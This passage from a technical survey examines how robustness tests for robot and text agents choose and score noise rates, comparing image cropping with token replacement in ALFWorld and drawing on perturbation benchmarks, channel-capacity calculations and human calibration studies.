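Another test in *LIBERO-VPro* suggests why. When a different object stood in the target's usual place, π0.5 succeeded 22% of the time and FastWAM 5%, and the arm often went for the wrong object. Extra objects that merely resembled the target in colour or shape did little harm. The models had apparently learned where the target normally is and reached for that spot whether or not they could see the target. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore treats success with a hidden object as a diagnostic sign, which may mean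 that the model is robust or that it wasn't using the picture of the object.

The timing of the damage also mattered. Blacking out the image or filling it with noise had little effect during the grasp but reduced performance more while the arm was reaching for the object or carrying it, though the size of the drop varied widely between models.

A smaller trial on a real arm, with ten attempts per condition, had the same main results. In a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in all ten attempts with the scene camera and in none without it. When another object was in the target's usual place, it succeeded once.

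Occlusion had larger effects in two other studies. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it the most damaging of 22 perturbations, with seven VLA models keeping on average only a third of their normal success. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) erased all objects from the scene camera's picture but left the wrist camera alone, and success fell from about 95% to between 36% and 57%. The models in that study had no separate reading of the arm's position, and erasing every object removes more information than erasing only the target, so the result is compatible with *LIBERO-VPro*. But it shows that a remembered location can't replace sight of the whole scene.

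Suh and colleagues confirmed that the hand matters. Erasing only the gripper's fingers from the wrist camera's image cut success to 25% for π0.5 and 13% for GR00T, another VLA model. Erasing them from the scene camera's image made little difference. The fingers often enter the wrist camera's image from the edge, the part that random crops remove most often.

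## What random replacement does to a text observation

ALFWorld's text observations are short enough that we can trace the effect of replacing each word. An agent that reaches a kitchen counter might receive the line "On the countertop 1, you see a cup 1, a fork 2, and a mug 1". If its task is to heat a mug, the only new information it needs from that line is "mug 1".

Token replacement swaps randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words) for arbitrary others. Yang and colleagues used it on Reflexion's observations. The table compares token replacement with other ways of damaging the end of the line.

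| Perturbation | Possible result | What is left of "mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement from the whole vocabulary | "and a river 1" | Nothing, but the error shows |
| Token replacement from ALFWorld's own words | "and a fork 1" | Nothing, and no error shows |
| Token deletion | "and a 1" | Nothing, but the gap shows |
| Character error (a wrong key) | "and a myg 1" | Most of the letters |
| Letter scrambling | "and a gmu 1" | All the letters, in the wrong order |
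| Word shuffling | "mug and 1 a" | The word, in the wrong place |

Character errors imitate typing mistakes, so they suit text that people write, such as the robot instructions in LIBERO-MOR. ALFWorld's observations are generated by a program, so they wouldn't have typing mistakes.

### Nonsense words and plausible errors

If "river" replaces "mug", the agent can tell that something is wrong. It doesn't know what the original word was, but it can type "examine countertop 1" to get the list again. If "fork" replaces "mug", the line ends "a fork 2, and a fork 1", which is an ordinary ALFWorld observation, so the agent can't detect the error by reading it. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests language models on a text grid game with both kinds of error, where noise turns some cells into unknown symbols and others into wrong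 ones. In information theory, too, a marked gap reduces channel capacity less than an unmarked error, because the reader knows where the loss is.

Corrupted numbers are especially hard to spot, because one number looks as plausible as another. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped neighbouring characters in a tenth of the words of school maths problems. Of the problems they had solved before the swaps, the models got 77% wrong when a swap affected a number and 33% wrong when none did. In ALFWorld, a changed number could send the agent looking for a "mug 2" that doesn't exist.

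An agent can discover some plausible errors by acting on them. If the text lists a fork that isn't there, an agent that wants a fork can type "take fork 1 from countertop 1" and learn of the mistake from the reply "Nothing happens". An agent that wants a mug moves on to the next receptacle without trying to take anything, so it gets no reply that contradicts the text.

Random replacement hides objects far more often than it invents them, and a hidden object is the error that the agent can't discover by acting. Suppose the tester draws replacements from the 73 kinds of object that Shridhar and colleagues' detector recognises. At a noise rate of 0.3, the word "mug" disappears from the line 30% of the time. On a counter with three other objects and no mug, one of the three names turns into "mug" only about 1% of the time (3 × 0.3 × 1/73).

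When a reply does contradict the agent, the agent must also use it. Shridhar and colleagues' agent tried up to five alternative commands after a failure, which raised its success on unseen text tasks from 22% to 37%. Some newer agents respond much less to this feedback. Chen and Chen took actions that had succeeded and changed the reply to "Nothing happens". GiGPO-7B, the strongest agent they tested, chose its next action almost exactly as before. It scored 0.03 on a scale from 0 (ignored the change) to 1 (responded fully).

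### How often the necessary words survive

If each word and number in the line is one token, and the tester replaces each token independently with probability p, the noise rate, then a given token survives with probability 1 − p, and n given tokens all survive with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.3, both tokens of "mug 1" survive with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The command "take mug 1 from countertop 1" uses four tokens from the line, which all survive with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

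| What has to survive | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mug" | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| "mug 1" | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| "mug 1" in at least one of two separate readings | 96% | 74% | 44% |
| "mug 1" and "countertop 1" | 66% | 24% | 6% |
| The same, if "countertop" is two tokens | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| All 16 words and numbers | 19% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

At a rate of 0.3, the agent receives an undamaged line only about once in 300 times, but it gets the mug's full name about half the time. Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that it is reasonable to count only the necessary tokens. They took maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences and damaged either the relevant part or an equal length of padding. Damaging the relevant part lowered the models' scores by 21 percentage points, while damaging the padding lowered them by 2.5, a drop that could be due to chance.

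The calculation overestimates the chance that long words stay intact. Language models often split unusual words into several tokens, and ALFWorld has many such words, including "sinkbasin" and "diningtable". If "countertop" takes up two tokens, the command needs five, and the chance that all of them are left intact falls to 17%. But the agent may not need every token, because "counterriver 1" in a kitchen almost certainly means the countertop.

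If the tester leaves the agent's commands intact, the agent can also get its location from its previous command, "go to countertop 1", instead of from the line. Then only "mug 1" has to survive, and the chance is back to 49%. An agent that reads "a mug river" can also guess that the missing number is 1. If it always guesses right, it needs only the token "mug", and the chance is 70%.

Repeated mentions give the agent more chances to read the name correctly. If it examines the counter again and the tester applies new noise, "mug 1" survives in at least one of the two readings with probability 1 − 0.51² = 0.74. But the second reading takes a step, and an agent that reads "a fork 1" has no reason to examine the counter again.

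Some agents get a second copy of the observation's information without asking, in the list of possible actions. Chen and Chen measured how much this matters by adding false entries that offered the target object at every receptacle. GiGPO-7B still solved 83.6% of the unseen tasks with the false list and 74.6% with empty observations, but only 23.9% with both. Shridhar and colleagues gave up on action lists because agents trained with them failed completely in the rendered rooms.

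The same noise rate can be much milder for images than for text. No crop at a rate of 0.3 can remove an apple from the middle of the picture, but token replacement at the same rate damages the mug's name in half of all lines, wherever in the line it appears. This difference could produce much of the gap between EMMA and Reflexion even if both models handled damaged input equally well.

### Repairing damaged text

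Language models have a reputation for reading heavily garbled text, partly because of *Unnatural Error Correction*. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news sentences and asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences. GPT-4's corrections removed 95% of the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the scrambled text into the original.

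Cao and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer questions about scrambled passages, and scored it by

(accuracy on scrambled text − accuracy on random letters) / (accuracy on original text − accuracy on random letters).

GPT-4 scored 87.8% under a formula that counts the "random letters" condition as zero. In that condition, the researchers replaced every letter of the affected words with a random one. Token replacement resembles this condition more than scrambling, because it also leaves nothing of the original word. The researchers didn't scramble numbers.

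Other models of the time were much worse at this. On scrambled maths problems with five possible answers, GPT-4 fell from 67% to 64%, but text-davinci-003, EMMA's teacher model, fell from 47% to 27%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues don't say which model Reflexion used, so we can't tell how well Reflexion could repair text in their test.

Scrambled words are recoverable partly because few English words differ only in the order of their inner letters, as "form" and "from" do. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, argues that context makes such words easy to tell apart. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), language models rely mainly on the form of a scrambled word and use context less flexibly than people do. If so, they are poorly equipped for token replacement, which leaves context as the only clue.

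*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares moving words with replacing them. The researchers had three models write out their reasoning on competition maths problems, altered that reasoning, and made each model answer immediately from the altered version. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reasoning text | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
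|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78 | 91 | 89 |
| All words in random order | 78 | 62 | 90 |
| All words replaced at random | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The models could find the answer when the words were shuffled but not when they were missing. Word order mattered much more in programming problems, where shuffling the words cut OLMo's score from 56% to almost zero. Order probably matters to an intermediate degree in a line of ALFWorld text, since "mug" is useful in any position but its number has to stay beside it.

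Character errors can still lower newer models' accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, on four sets of reasoning questions with one wrong letter in each of a tenth of the words. Its average accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, or from 91% to 76% with extended reasoning switched on. The researchers attribute such losses mainly to misspelt words breaking into unfamiliar tokens, which also draw the model's attention away from the rest of the text.

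Splitting words up is not always so damaging. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) fed school maths problems to models one character at a time, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93%. When they inserted an invisible junk character after every letter, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 89% of the problems, down from 94%. The smaller Qwen3-30B fell from 96% to 58%, and to 2% with three junk characters after each letter. These insertions keep all the original letters in order, whereas a wrong key replaces one, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

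Zhu and colleagues also built a program to find and correct damaged words before the model read them. It found them fairly reliably but restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and accuracy didn't reliably improve in any of eight tests. Wrong corrections did more harm than the misspellings they replaced, because they looked like normal words. An agent that "corrects" a meaningless token to "fork" would likewise no longer be able to see the error.

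### Errors from an object detector

In a real house, a text agent would depend on recognition software, whose mistakes are not random words. Shridhar and colleagues tested this kind of setup in ALFWorld by giving their text agent sentences made from an object detector's output. They trained the detector, Mask R-CNN, on 50,000 images from the simulator. It finds and outlines the objects in each image, and a template turns the results into a sentence in ALFWorld's usual form.

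| Setting | Source of the object list | Movement | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text world | True state | Text only | 40% | 35% |
| Rendered rooms | True state | Instant | 37% | 26% |
| Rendered rooms | Detector | Route planner | 19% | 10% |

With the detector, the agent lost more than half of its remaining success on unseen tasks. Some of this loss had causes other than wrong sentences. The agent also had to move through the room and could collide with things, and the simulator used the detector's outlines to identify the object to grasp, so a bad outline could spoil an action even when the sentence was right. In agents trained on one task type each, the loss ranged from 7 percentage points for Pick & Place to 44 for Heat & Place.

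A detector's errors are nearly always plausible, because it can only output one of 73 names. They also affect only the objects, since the template supplies the other words and a ready-made map supplies the names of the receptacles. Looking again may not help, because the detector will probably make the same mistake from the same view. But reports of whether an action succeeded remain true, whereas random replacement can corrupt those too.

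Replacing tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary poorly imitates the errors of an object detector. A closer imitation would swap object names only for other object names, sometimes omit an object, and repeat the same error whenever the agent returned to the same spot.

Shridhar and colleagues also trained two agents that received image features instead of the detector's sentences. These agents solved 6% and 4.5% of the unseen tasks, while the agent that read the sentences solved 10%. Text with realistic errors thus did better than images in 2020, although all three agents were very weak by current standards.

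### How seldom agents question altered inputs

A plausible error is less dangerous if the agent checks what it reads against other sources. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in office and software tasks. They altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. In each, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, which gives twelve combinations. One language model wrote the changes to look natural, and another checked that the task was still solvable.

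Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with each task run once unaltered and once with each of the twelve changes. APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon requires agents to use several software tools and gives credit only for complete success. The table shows results for six of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | APEX-Agents, unaltered | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, unaltered | Toolathlon, altered |
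|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Every model did worse with altered inputs, losing on average 22% of its unaltered score on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best unaltered score on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it, so a high score on unaltered tasks did not guarantee robustness. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models this trend could be due to chance.

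The percentages can't predict an ALFWorld agent's losses, because these changes are not random noise and don't affect the observations that arrive step by step. The results do support the distinction between visible and plausible errors. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five. Xu and colleagues point out that a tool with a false description still runs and produces no error message. Each of these figures comes from only about 20 cases.

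They also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the unaltered task and failed the altered one. In 27, the agent's output never mentioned a possible problem. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its inputs. The most common mistake, in 13 cases, was to carry a false value through to the final answer. Because the audit covers only failures, it doesn't show how often the model detected a change and recovered.

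In one APEX-Agents task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add by subtracting the multiple paid for the target company from the buyer's trading multiple, then multiplying by the target's earnings. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from the earlier conversation. The agent then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097 million, which is the price of the target company. The missing figure still appeared twice in the slides the agent had been given, but the agent searched them only for the earnings.

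## What a noise rate measures and how it is chosen

The noise rate sets how much of an observation a tester perturbs. Yang and colleagues plotted the success of EMMA and Reflexion against a single rate, which governed both the cropping of EMMA's images and the replacement of tokens in Reflexion's text. *EMAC+* (2025) reports a later repetition of the test using the same method. Neither paper defines the rate. Comparing the two agents at equal rates is fair only if the same rate adds similar difficulty for both, and that depends first on what the rate measures.

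### What the number counts

Suppose an LLM agent reads a line of 16 tokens, a VLM agent receives a picture that its encoder splits into 196 patches, and an episode lasts 20 steps. A noise rate of 0.3 could then mean any of the following.

| What the tester counts | Effect of a rate of 0.3 | What the rate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Image area | A crop keeps 70% of the picture | Where the crop lies |
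| Image patches | About 59 of the 196 patches turn black | Whether they are scattered or form a block |
| Tokens | About 5 of the 16 tokens change | Which tokens change, and into what |
| Characters | About 3 in 10 letters change | How many words they fall in |
| Steps | About 6 of the 20 observations are damaged | How badly each is damaged |

A noise rate applied per step can give a much milder test than the same rate applied per token. At 0.3 per step, about 14 of the 20 observations arrive intact, whereas at 0.3 per token, hardly any 16-token line arrives intact.

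When a noise rate applies to each character, long words are more likely to be corrupted than short ones. If each letter is changed with probability 0.1, "mug" stays intact 73% of the time (0.9³) and "countertop" only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The rate for the same damage also depends on whether words or letters are counted. Zhu and colleagues put one wrong letter into 10% of the words in their reasoning questions, which is about 2% of the letters if the average word has five.

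The tester must also decide whether the rate is a fixed share or a probability. With a fixed share of 30%, five of the 16 tokens in every line are replaced, after rounding. If each token instead has its own 30% chance of being replaced, between three and seven tokens change in about 83% of lines, and half or more change in roughly one line in 13.

Some researchers put several kinds of damage on one scale. Xie and colleagues, who trained robot models on gradually harder perturbations, gave each perturbation a difficulty between 0 and 1:

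- For text, it is the amount of corruption divided by the length of the instruction.
- For occlusion, it is the covered share of the image.
- For noise and colour changes, it is the size of the change in pixel values relative to the size of the original values.
- For rotations and shifts, it is the size of the movement divided by the largest movement allowed.

This makes it easy to schedule training from mild to severe, but the same difficulty score can describe very different corruptions. Replacing 30% of an instruction's letters with look-alike symbols scores 0.3. Adding gibberish 30% as long as the instruction also scores 0.3, though it leaves every original word in place. A rotation's score depends on the largest angle allowed, so doubling that maximum halves the score of the same rotation. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such hand-designed measures may not fully capture real-world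 uncertainty.

### Do equal rates put equal strain on the agents?

One way to check a noise rate is to calculate how often the agent still receives what it needs. At a rate of 0.3, an object in the middle of the picture survives every area crop, while "mug 1" survives token replacement only 49% of the time. The tester would have to crop away about 83% of the area for the picture's central point to survive at that same 49% rate.

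In ALFWorld, using equal rates for cropping and token replacement makes the test easier for EMMA than for Reflexion. Averaged over all positions in a picture, a point survives a 30% area crop 70% of the time, as does a single token at a replacement rate of 0.3. Equal rates would therefore be reasonable if objects were equally likely to appear anywhere and each name took up one token. But the object is often near the middle of the picture, where a crop is less likely to remove it, and most names include a number, so they take up more than one token.

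The image and text observations also contain different amounts of information. *VIPER* (2025), a study of an agent that turns images into descriptions before acting, notes that ALFWorld's text contains details that the image lacks. A 30% noise rate therefore removes a different amount of information from each, even before considering which parts the agent needs.

### Redundancy and the masking rates used in training

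An observation is redundant to the extent that a reader can work out missing parts from the rest. Images are usually much more redundant than text. If a tester blacks out one patch in the middle of a wooden table, the surrounding patches show what was probably there. But if a tester deletes "mug" from a list of objects on a counter, the rest of the list gives little indication of the missing word.

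Two training methods reflect this difference. Masked autoencoders, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2021, learn about images by reconstructing the 75% of patches that are hidden during training. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, learned about text by predicting a hidden 15% of the tokens. If only 15% of an image were hidden, a network could fill most gaps by continuing nearby colours and textures, and would learn little about objects.

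The developers chose to damage 15% of a text and 75% of an image because those rates produced useful training, so the rates don't show that the two amounts of damage are equivalent. A useful rate can also change with the model. In 2022, Wettig, Gao and colleagues found that large BERT-style models learned better with 40% of the tokens hidden than with 15%. The damage also differs from that in the ALFWorld test. Masked autoencoders hide scattered patches and do worse when the hidden patches form large blocks, but a crop always removes connected areas. BERT marks most of the hidden tokens with a special symbol and replaces only a tenth of them, or 1.5% of the text, with random tokens.

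ALFWorld's text is unusual because its fixed templates make part of it highly redundant. In "On the countertop 1, you see a cup 1, a fork 2, and a mug 1", eight of the 16 words and numbers belong to the template, and a reader who knows the template can restore them. The other eight are names and numbers, which are much harder to guess. A noise rate of 0.3 replaces about five of the 16, and about half of those are template words that the agent could do without.

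### How much information gets through

Channel capacity, a measure from information theory, puts different kinds of damage on a common scale. It is the largest average number of bits of information per symbol that a sender can transmit reliably through a channel. For text, the symbols are tokens. Let q be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p the probability that noise affects any given token, independently of the others. An undamaged token can carry log₂ q bits, which is about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

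If the noise erases a token and leaves a visible gap, the capacity per token is

C = (1 − p) log₂ q.

If the noise instead substitutes one of the other q − 1 tokens, each equally likely, the capacity is

C = log₂ q − H(p) − p log₂(q − 1), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The term H(p) is the reader's uncertainty about whether a token is wrong. The term p log₂(q − 1) is the remaining uncertainty about what the original token was. The table gives the share of the original capacity that remains. A vocabulary of 32,000 was typical of language models in 2023, and 73 is the number of object names that Shridhar and colleagues' detector could output.

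| p | Erasure, any vocabulary | Substitution, 32,000 tokens | Substitution, 73 tokens | Substitution, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 87% | 82% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 64% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 43% | 34% | 28% |

At p = 0.3, the reader loses about 0.9 bits per token from not knowing which tokens are wrong, whatever the vocabulary size. That is 6% of the 15 bits a token from the large vocabulary can carry, but 20% of the 4.3 bits for a vocabulary of 20. Erasing 30% of the tokens leaves 70% of the capacity. To leave the same share, a tester could substitute about 25% of the tokens if the vocabulary is large, but only about 16% if it is small.

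The formula counts only replacements that change the token. If the tester draws from all 20 tokens, one draw in 20 returns the original, so a nominal rate of 0.3 becomes an actual rate of 0.285.

Capacity is an upper limit on how much information a sender can convey reliably by adding extra symbols to long messages so that the reader can correct errors. ALFWorld's text generator adds no such symbols and writes each object's name only once, so an agent can recover much less than the capacity suggests.

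Capacity also doesn't measure relevance to the task, because the formulas treat "a" and "mug" alike. At a substitution rate of 0.3 with the large vocabulary, a 16-token line keeps a capacity of about 150 bits. Chen and Chen's fixed script needs at most one bit of information, which is whether the wanted object is there. The noise can destroy that bit while nearly all the rest of the line gets through.

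The same problem arises with images. If each patch counts as one symbol, a crop and a scattered mask that each remove 30% of the patches leave the same capacity, but only the mask can remove a small object in the centre.

### Even grids and severity levels

The simplest way to choose rates is to space them evenly: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. An even grid is easy to repeat, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what looks severe, and shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point.

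The weakness of using the same noise rates for every perturbation is that some perturbations start to matter at lower rates than others. As the rate rises from 0 to 0.5, the chance that "mug 1" survives text corruption falls from 100% to 25%. The central point of an image survives every crop until the crop removes more than three quarters of the area, and at a rate of 0.9 its chance of surviving is about 21%. Testing only rates up to 0.5 could therefore produce a steep curve for an LLM agent and an almost flat one for a VLM agent, even if both made perfect use of whatever they received.

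Many image tests use graded severity levels instead. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of damaged photographs, has five levels for each kind of damage, and each level fixes a setting such as the strength of a blur. Other researchers can reuse these settings and compare results. Levels can also describe damage that has no natural percentage, such as fog. But the same level can remove different shares of the input for different kinds of damage. The strongest level in LIBERO-MOR covers 40% of the image but corrupts 24% of the characters in an instruction.

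A level that looks severe to people may be easy for a model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models with 49 kinds of image damage, most of them at three levels. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Mild glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points, more than the strongest glass blur did. Turning the picture upside down removes nothing from it but lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded kinds of damage caused at full strength.

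Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how these models divide an image into patches. Darkening leaves the arrangement within each patch intact, but glass blur and resizing disturb it. If they are right, crop-and-resize both removes content and alters the patches that remain. A tester could separate these effects by shrinking and enlarging the whole image without cropping it.

### Rates measured from real faults

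A tester who wants to predict performance in a particular house can measure the faults there. The tester runs the camera and recognition software, has people label a sample of the images, and counts how often the software misses an object or misnames it. The counts provide both a rate and a list of likely errors. For example, the software might often mistake a mug for a cup but never for something unrelated.

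In the ALFWorld simulator, Shridhar and colleagues similarly gave their agent sentences made from a detector's output. They didn't need to choose a noise rate, because the detector made its own mistakes.

Measured rates make a test realistic, but they apply only to the equipment, rooms and lighting in the sample. Measuring them also takes a lot of data. If software misnames an object in 30 of 1,000 independent images, the estimated rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames per second, 1,000 frames cover only 33 seconds, and all 30 errors could come from one badly lit mug. Real errors come in runs, which testers would miss if they applied a 3% error rate independently at every step.

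### Keeping the meaning intact

Another approach is to limit the damage so that the correct answer doesn't change. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* for twelve models that handle images together with text. They used 17 kinds of image damage at five levels and 16 kinds of text damage, most at five levels, for a total of 85 image conditions and 60 text conditions. The text damage included typing errors, synonyms, deleted words and changes of style.

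For text, they used a language model to score how similar in meaning the damaged sentence was to the original. If the score fell below a threshold, they damaged the original again in a new random way, dropping the sentence after 100 failed attempts. For images, they used the standard ImageNet-C strengths and measured the loss of quality afterwards. Ten volunteers then judged 5,000 image-text pairs each, with either the image or the text damaged, and found that 99% still belonged together.

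These checks limit how badly the images and text are damaged, but they don't make the damage equal, because a similarity score for sentences and a set of blur settings have no common unit. Even the measures of image quality are a poor guide to difficulty. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, images with the strongest settings of eight kinds of noise and blur scored between 0.19 and 0.36. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera rushing forward, had the highest score of the eight but did the most harm overall.

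Whether models appear more sensitive to image damage or text damage depends on the task, even when the perturbations stay the same. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models were more sensitive to image damage overall. But in visual reasoning, where a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, all five models tested lost at least as much accuracy to text damage as to image damage. One of them, TCL, lost 4.4% of its accuracy to image damage and 11.0% to text damage on the test set.

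A limit on how much the corruption may change a sentence's meaning would suit ALFWorld poorly. The test by Yang and colleagues is meant to corrupt facts, and a strict limit would exclude those changes. A loose limit could allow them, since replacing "mug" with "fork" changes only one token in 16 and the two lines might still score as similar. A check for ALFWorld would have to test the object's name rather than the whole sentence.

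*SPARC* (2026), a method for matching images with captions, still uses the 85 image and 60 text conditions that Qiu and colleagues designed, and reports averages that give each condition equal weight. Half of the text conditions alter characters, so the text average depends heavily on how well a model handles misspellings.

### Calibration to human recognition

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to that benchmark, puts text, images and sound on one scale and reports a human check of the damaged images and sound at each severity. Kang, Wu and colleagues asked 14 models 273 questions about short videos and pictures with sound and text, applying each kind of damage at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. For occlusion and deleted words, these numbers are percentages of the image or text. For other kinds of damage, they are only labels. Severity 70 means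 random noise with a standard deviation of 90 in the pixel values, or words shuffled within groups of eight.

Annotators judged whether they could still make sense of the damaged images and sound. The table gives the percentage of images they rejected.

| Damage | Severity 10 | Severity 30 | Severity 50 | Severity 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 8 | 33 | 65 | 83 |
| Darkening | 3 | 7 | 21 | 52 |
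| Pixel noise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At severity 70, pixel noise lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 11.4 percentage points, although people could still make sense of nearly all the images. This is good evidence of a weakness in the models. With occlusion at the same severity, most images had lost the content the question was about, so wrong answers would have shown little about the models.

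*SnapBench* (2026), a benchmark for searching with photos taken on a phone, found the same problem with cropping. At the strongest of its three levels, cropping and four similar kinds of damage left the target identifiable in only 10% of images. The missing targets accounted for 89% of the drop in how often the correct result ranked first.

Kang and colleagues excluded the images that annotators had rejected, which makes the remaining questions answerable but also leaves an easier sample. At the highest level of occlusion, only about one in six images passed the check, which may be why Gemini 3 Flash seemed to lose just 0.6 points there.

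A human baseline also allows a fairer comparison between text and images. On questions whose original answers remained valid, the most harmful text damage lowered the models' accuracy by 10.7 points and people's by 1.8, while the most harmful image damage lowered the models' accuracy by 11.0 points and people's by 2.2. The difference between the models' loss and people's was therefore practically the same for text (8.9 points) and images (8.8 points).

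When averaged over all kinds of damage, however, accuracy fell faster with text severity than with image severity for all 14 models. The image average includes several kinds of damage that barely affected the models, such as lower resolution, so a different selection could have reversed the result. These models could also use other sources when one was damaged, unlike an ALFWorld agent with a single kind of observation.

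Human recognition has limits as a standard. Checking thousands of damaged inputs is expensive, and damaged text can be readable but false. If "a mug 1" is changed to "a fork 1", for example, it is just as easy to read. Kang and colleagues exempted text from the check of every damaged version because it remained readable, but they separately tested, on a sample, whether people could still find the original answer.

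### Calibration to lost task information

Saxena and colleagues measured how much of an image's usefulness each perturbation destroyed. They ran a blank control and computed

relative loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy with damage) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image).

A relative loss of 100% means that the damaged image is no more useful than no image. On MMBench, images raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points and mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points, a relative loss of about 17%. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions that models can partly answer from general knowledge, images raised accuracy by only 11.9 points. The same blur lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points there, but the relative loss was 45%.

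The ratio becomes unreliable when the image contributes little. For Qwen3-VL-4B, images added only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and the average relative loss was −6.8%, which would mean damage made the images slightly more useful. When the denominator is this small, a few lucky answers can change the ratio considerably.

On ALFWorld, the ratio shows how much an agent depends on its observations. GiGPO-7B solved 91.8% of the unseen tasks normally and 74.6% with empty observations, so the observations contributed about 17 points. Noise that lowered its success rate to 83% would remove about half of that contribution, even though the agent would still solve most tasks.

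Testers can't use this ratio to set the rates for a comparison between two agents, because raising the noise until both have lost half of what their observations contribute makes the losses equal by design. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) avoids this by treating the amount of noise as a result, comparing how much perturbation of the image, the text or both is needed to make a model fail. Image and text perturbations are still measured in different units, so it is safer to rank two models on the same type of input than to rank images against text.

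For ALFWorld, a better way to match noise rates is to check what each observation still contains. The simulator records where every object is, so a tester could check whether the wanted object is still in the frame after each crop, and whether its full name is still in the line after each token replacement. The tester could then compare EMMA and Reflexion at settings where the object or its name remains equally often. For an object in the middle of the picture, a token rate of 0.3 would correspond to a crop of about 83% of the area. This method ignores false information and any help from the surroundings, but it would remove the largest known imbalance in the test.

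### The case for equal rates

Equal nominal rates are practical because they require no annotators, similarity scores or access to the simulator's records. Another laboratory can repeat the test from a short description that states what the rate counts. Equal rates also work well for agents with the same kind of observation. A 30% crop removes the same amount from EMMA's image as from EMAC+'s, so any difference in strain comes from the agents.

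Replacing tokens at a given rate removes the needed object more often than cropping an image at the same rate. An LLM agent that kept up with a VLM agent at equal rates would therefore have shown impressive robustness. Yang and colleagues found that the LLM agent fell behind, which is weaker evidence of a difference in robustness because the text was treated more harshly. Readers could estimate how much of the gap comes from that treatment if the published graph came with the crop sizes, the list of replacement tokens and a count of how often the needed object survived.

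## How robustness is scored, and when a good score misleads

The tester measures an agent's success rate at each chosen noise rate, then combines these success rates into a robustness score. One agent can be more robust than another by one of the usual scores and less robust by a different one. An agent can also do well on all of these scores only because it never used the input that the tester damaged.

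### Drop, retention and area

Let S(r) be an agent's success rate at noise rate r, so that S(0) is its clean success rate.

- The absolute drop is S(0) − S(r), in percentage points.
- Retention is S(r) / S(0), the share of the clean success rate that survives.
- The area under the success curve is the average of S(r) over all rates from 0 to the highest one tested. With only a few tested rates, the tester joins the points with straight lines. For three evenly spaced rates, the area is the first value plus twice the second plus the third, divided by four.

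The numbers below are invented to show how these scores can conflict.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 90% | 72% |
| Success at a rate of 0.25 | 48% | 70% |
| Success at a rate of 0.5 | 45% | 34% |
| Absolute drop at 0.5 | 45 points | 38 points |
| Retention at 0.5 | 50% | 47% |
| Area from 0 to 0.5 | 58% | 62% |

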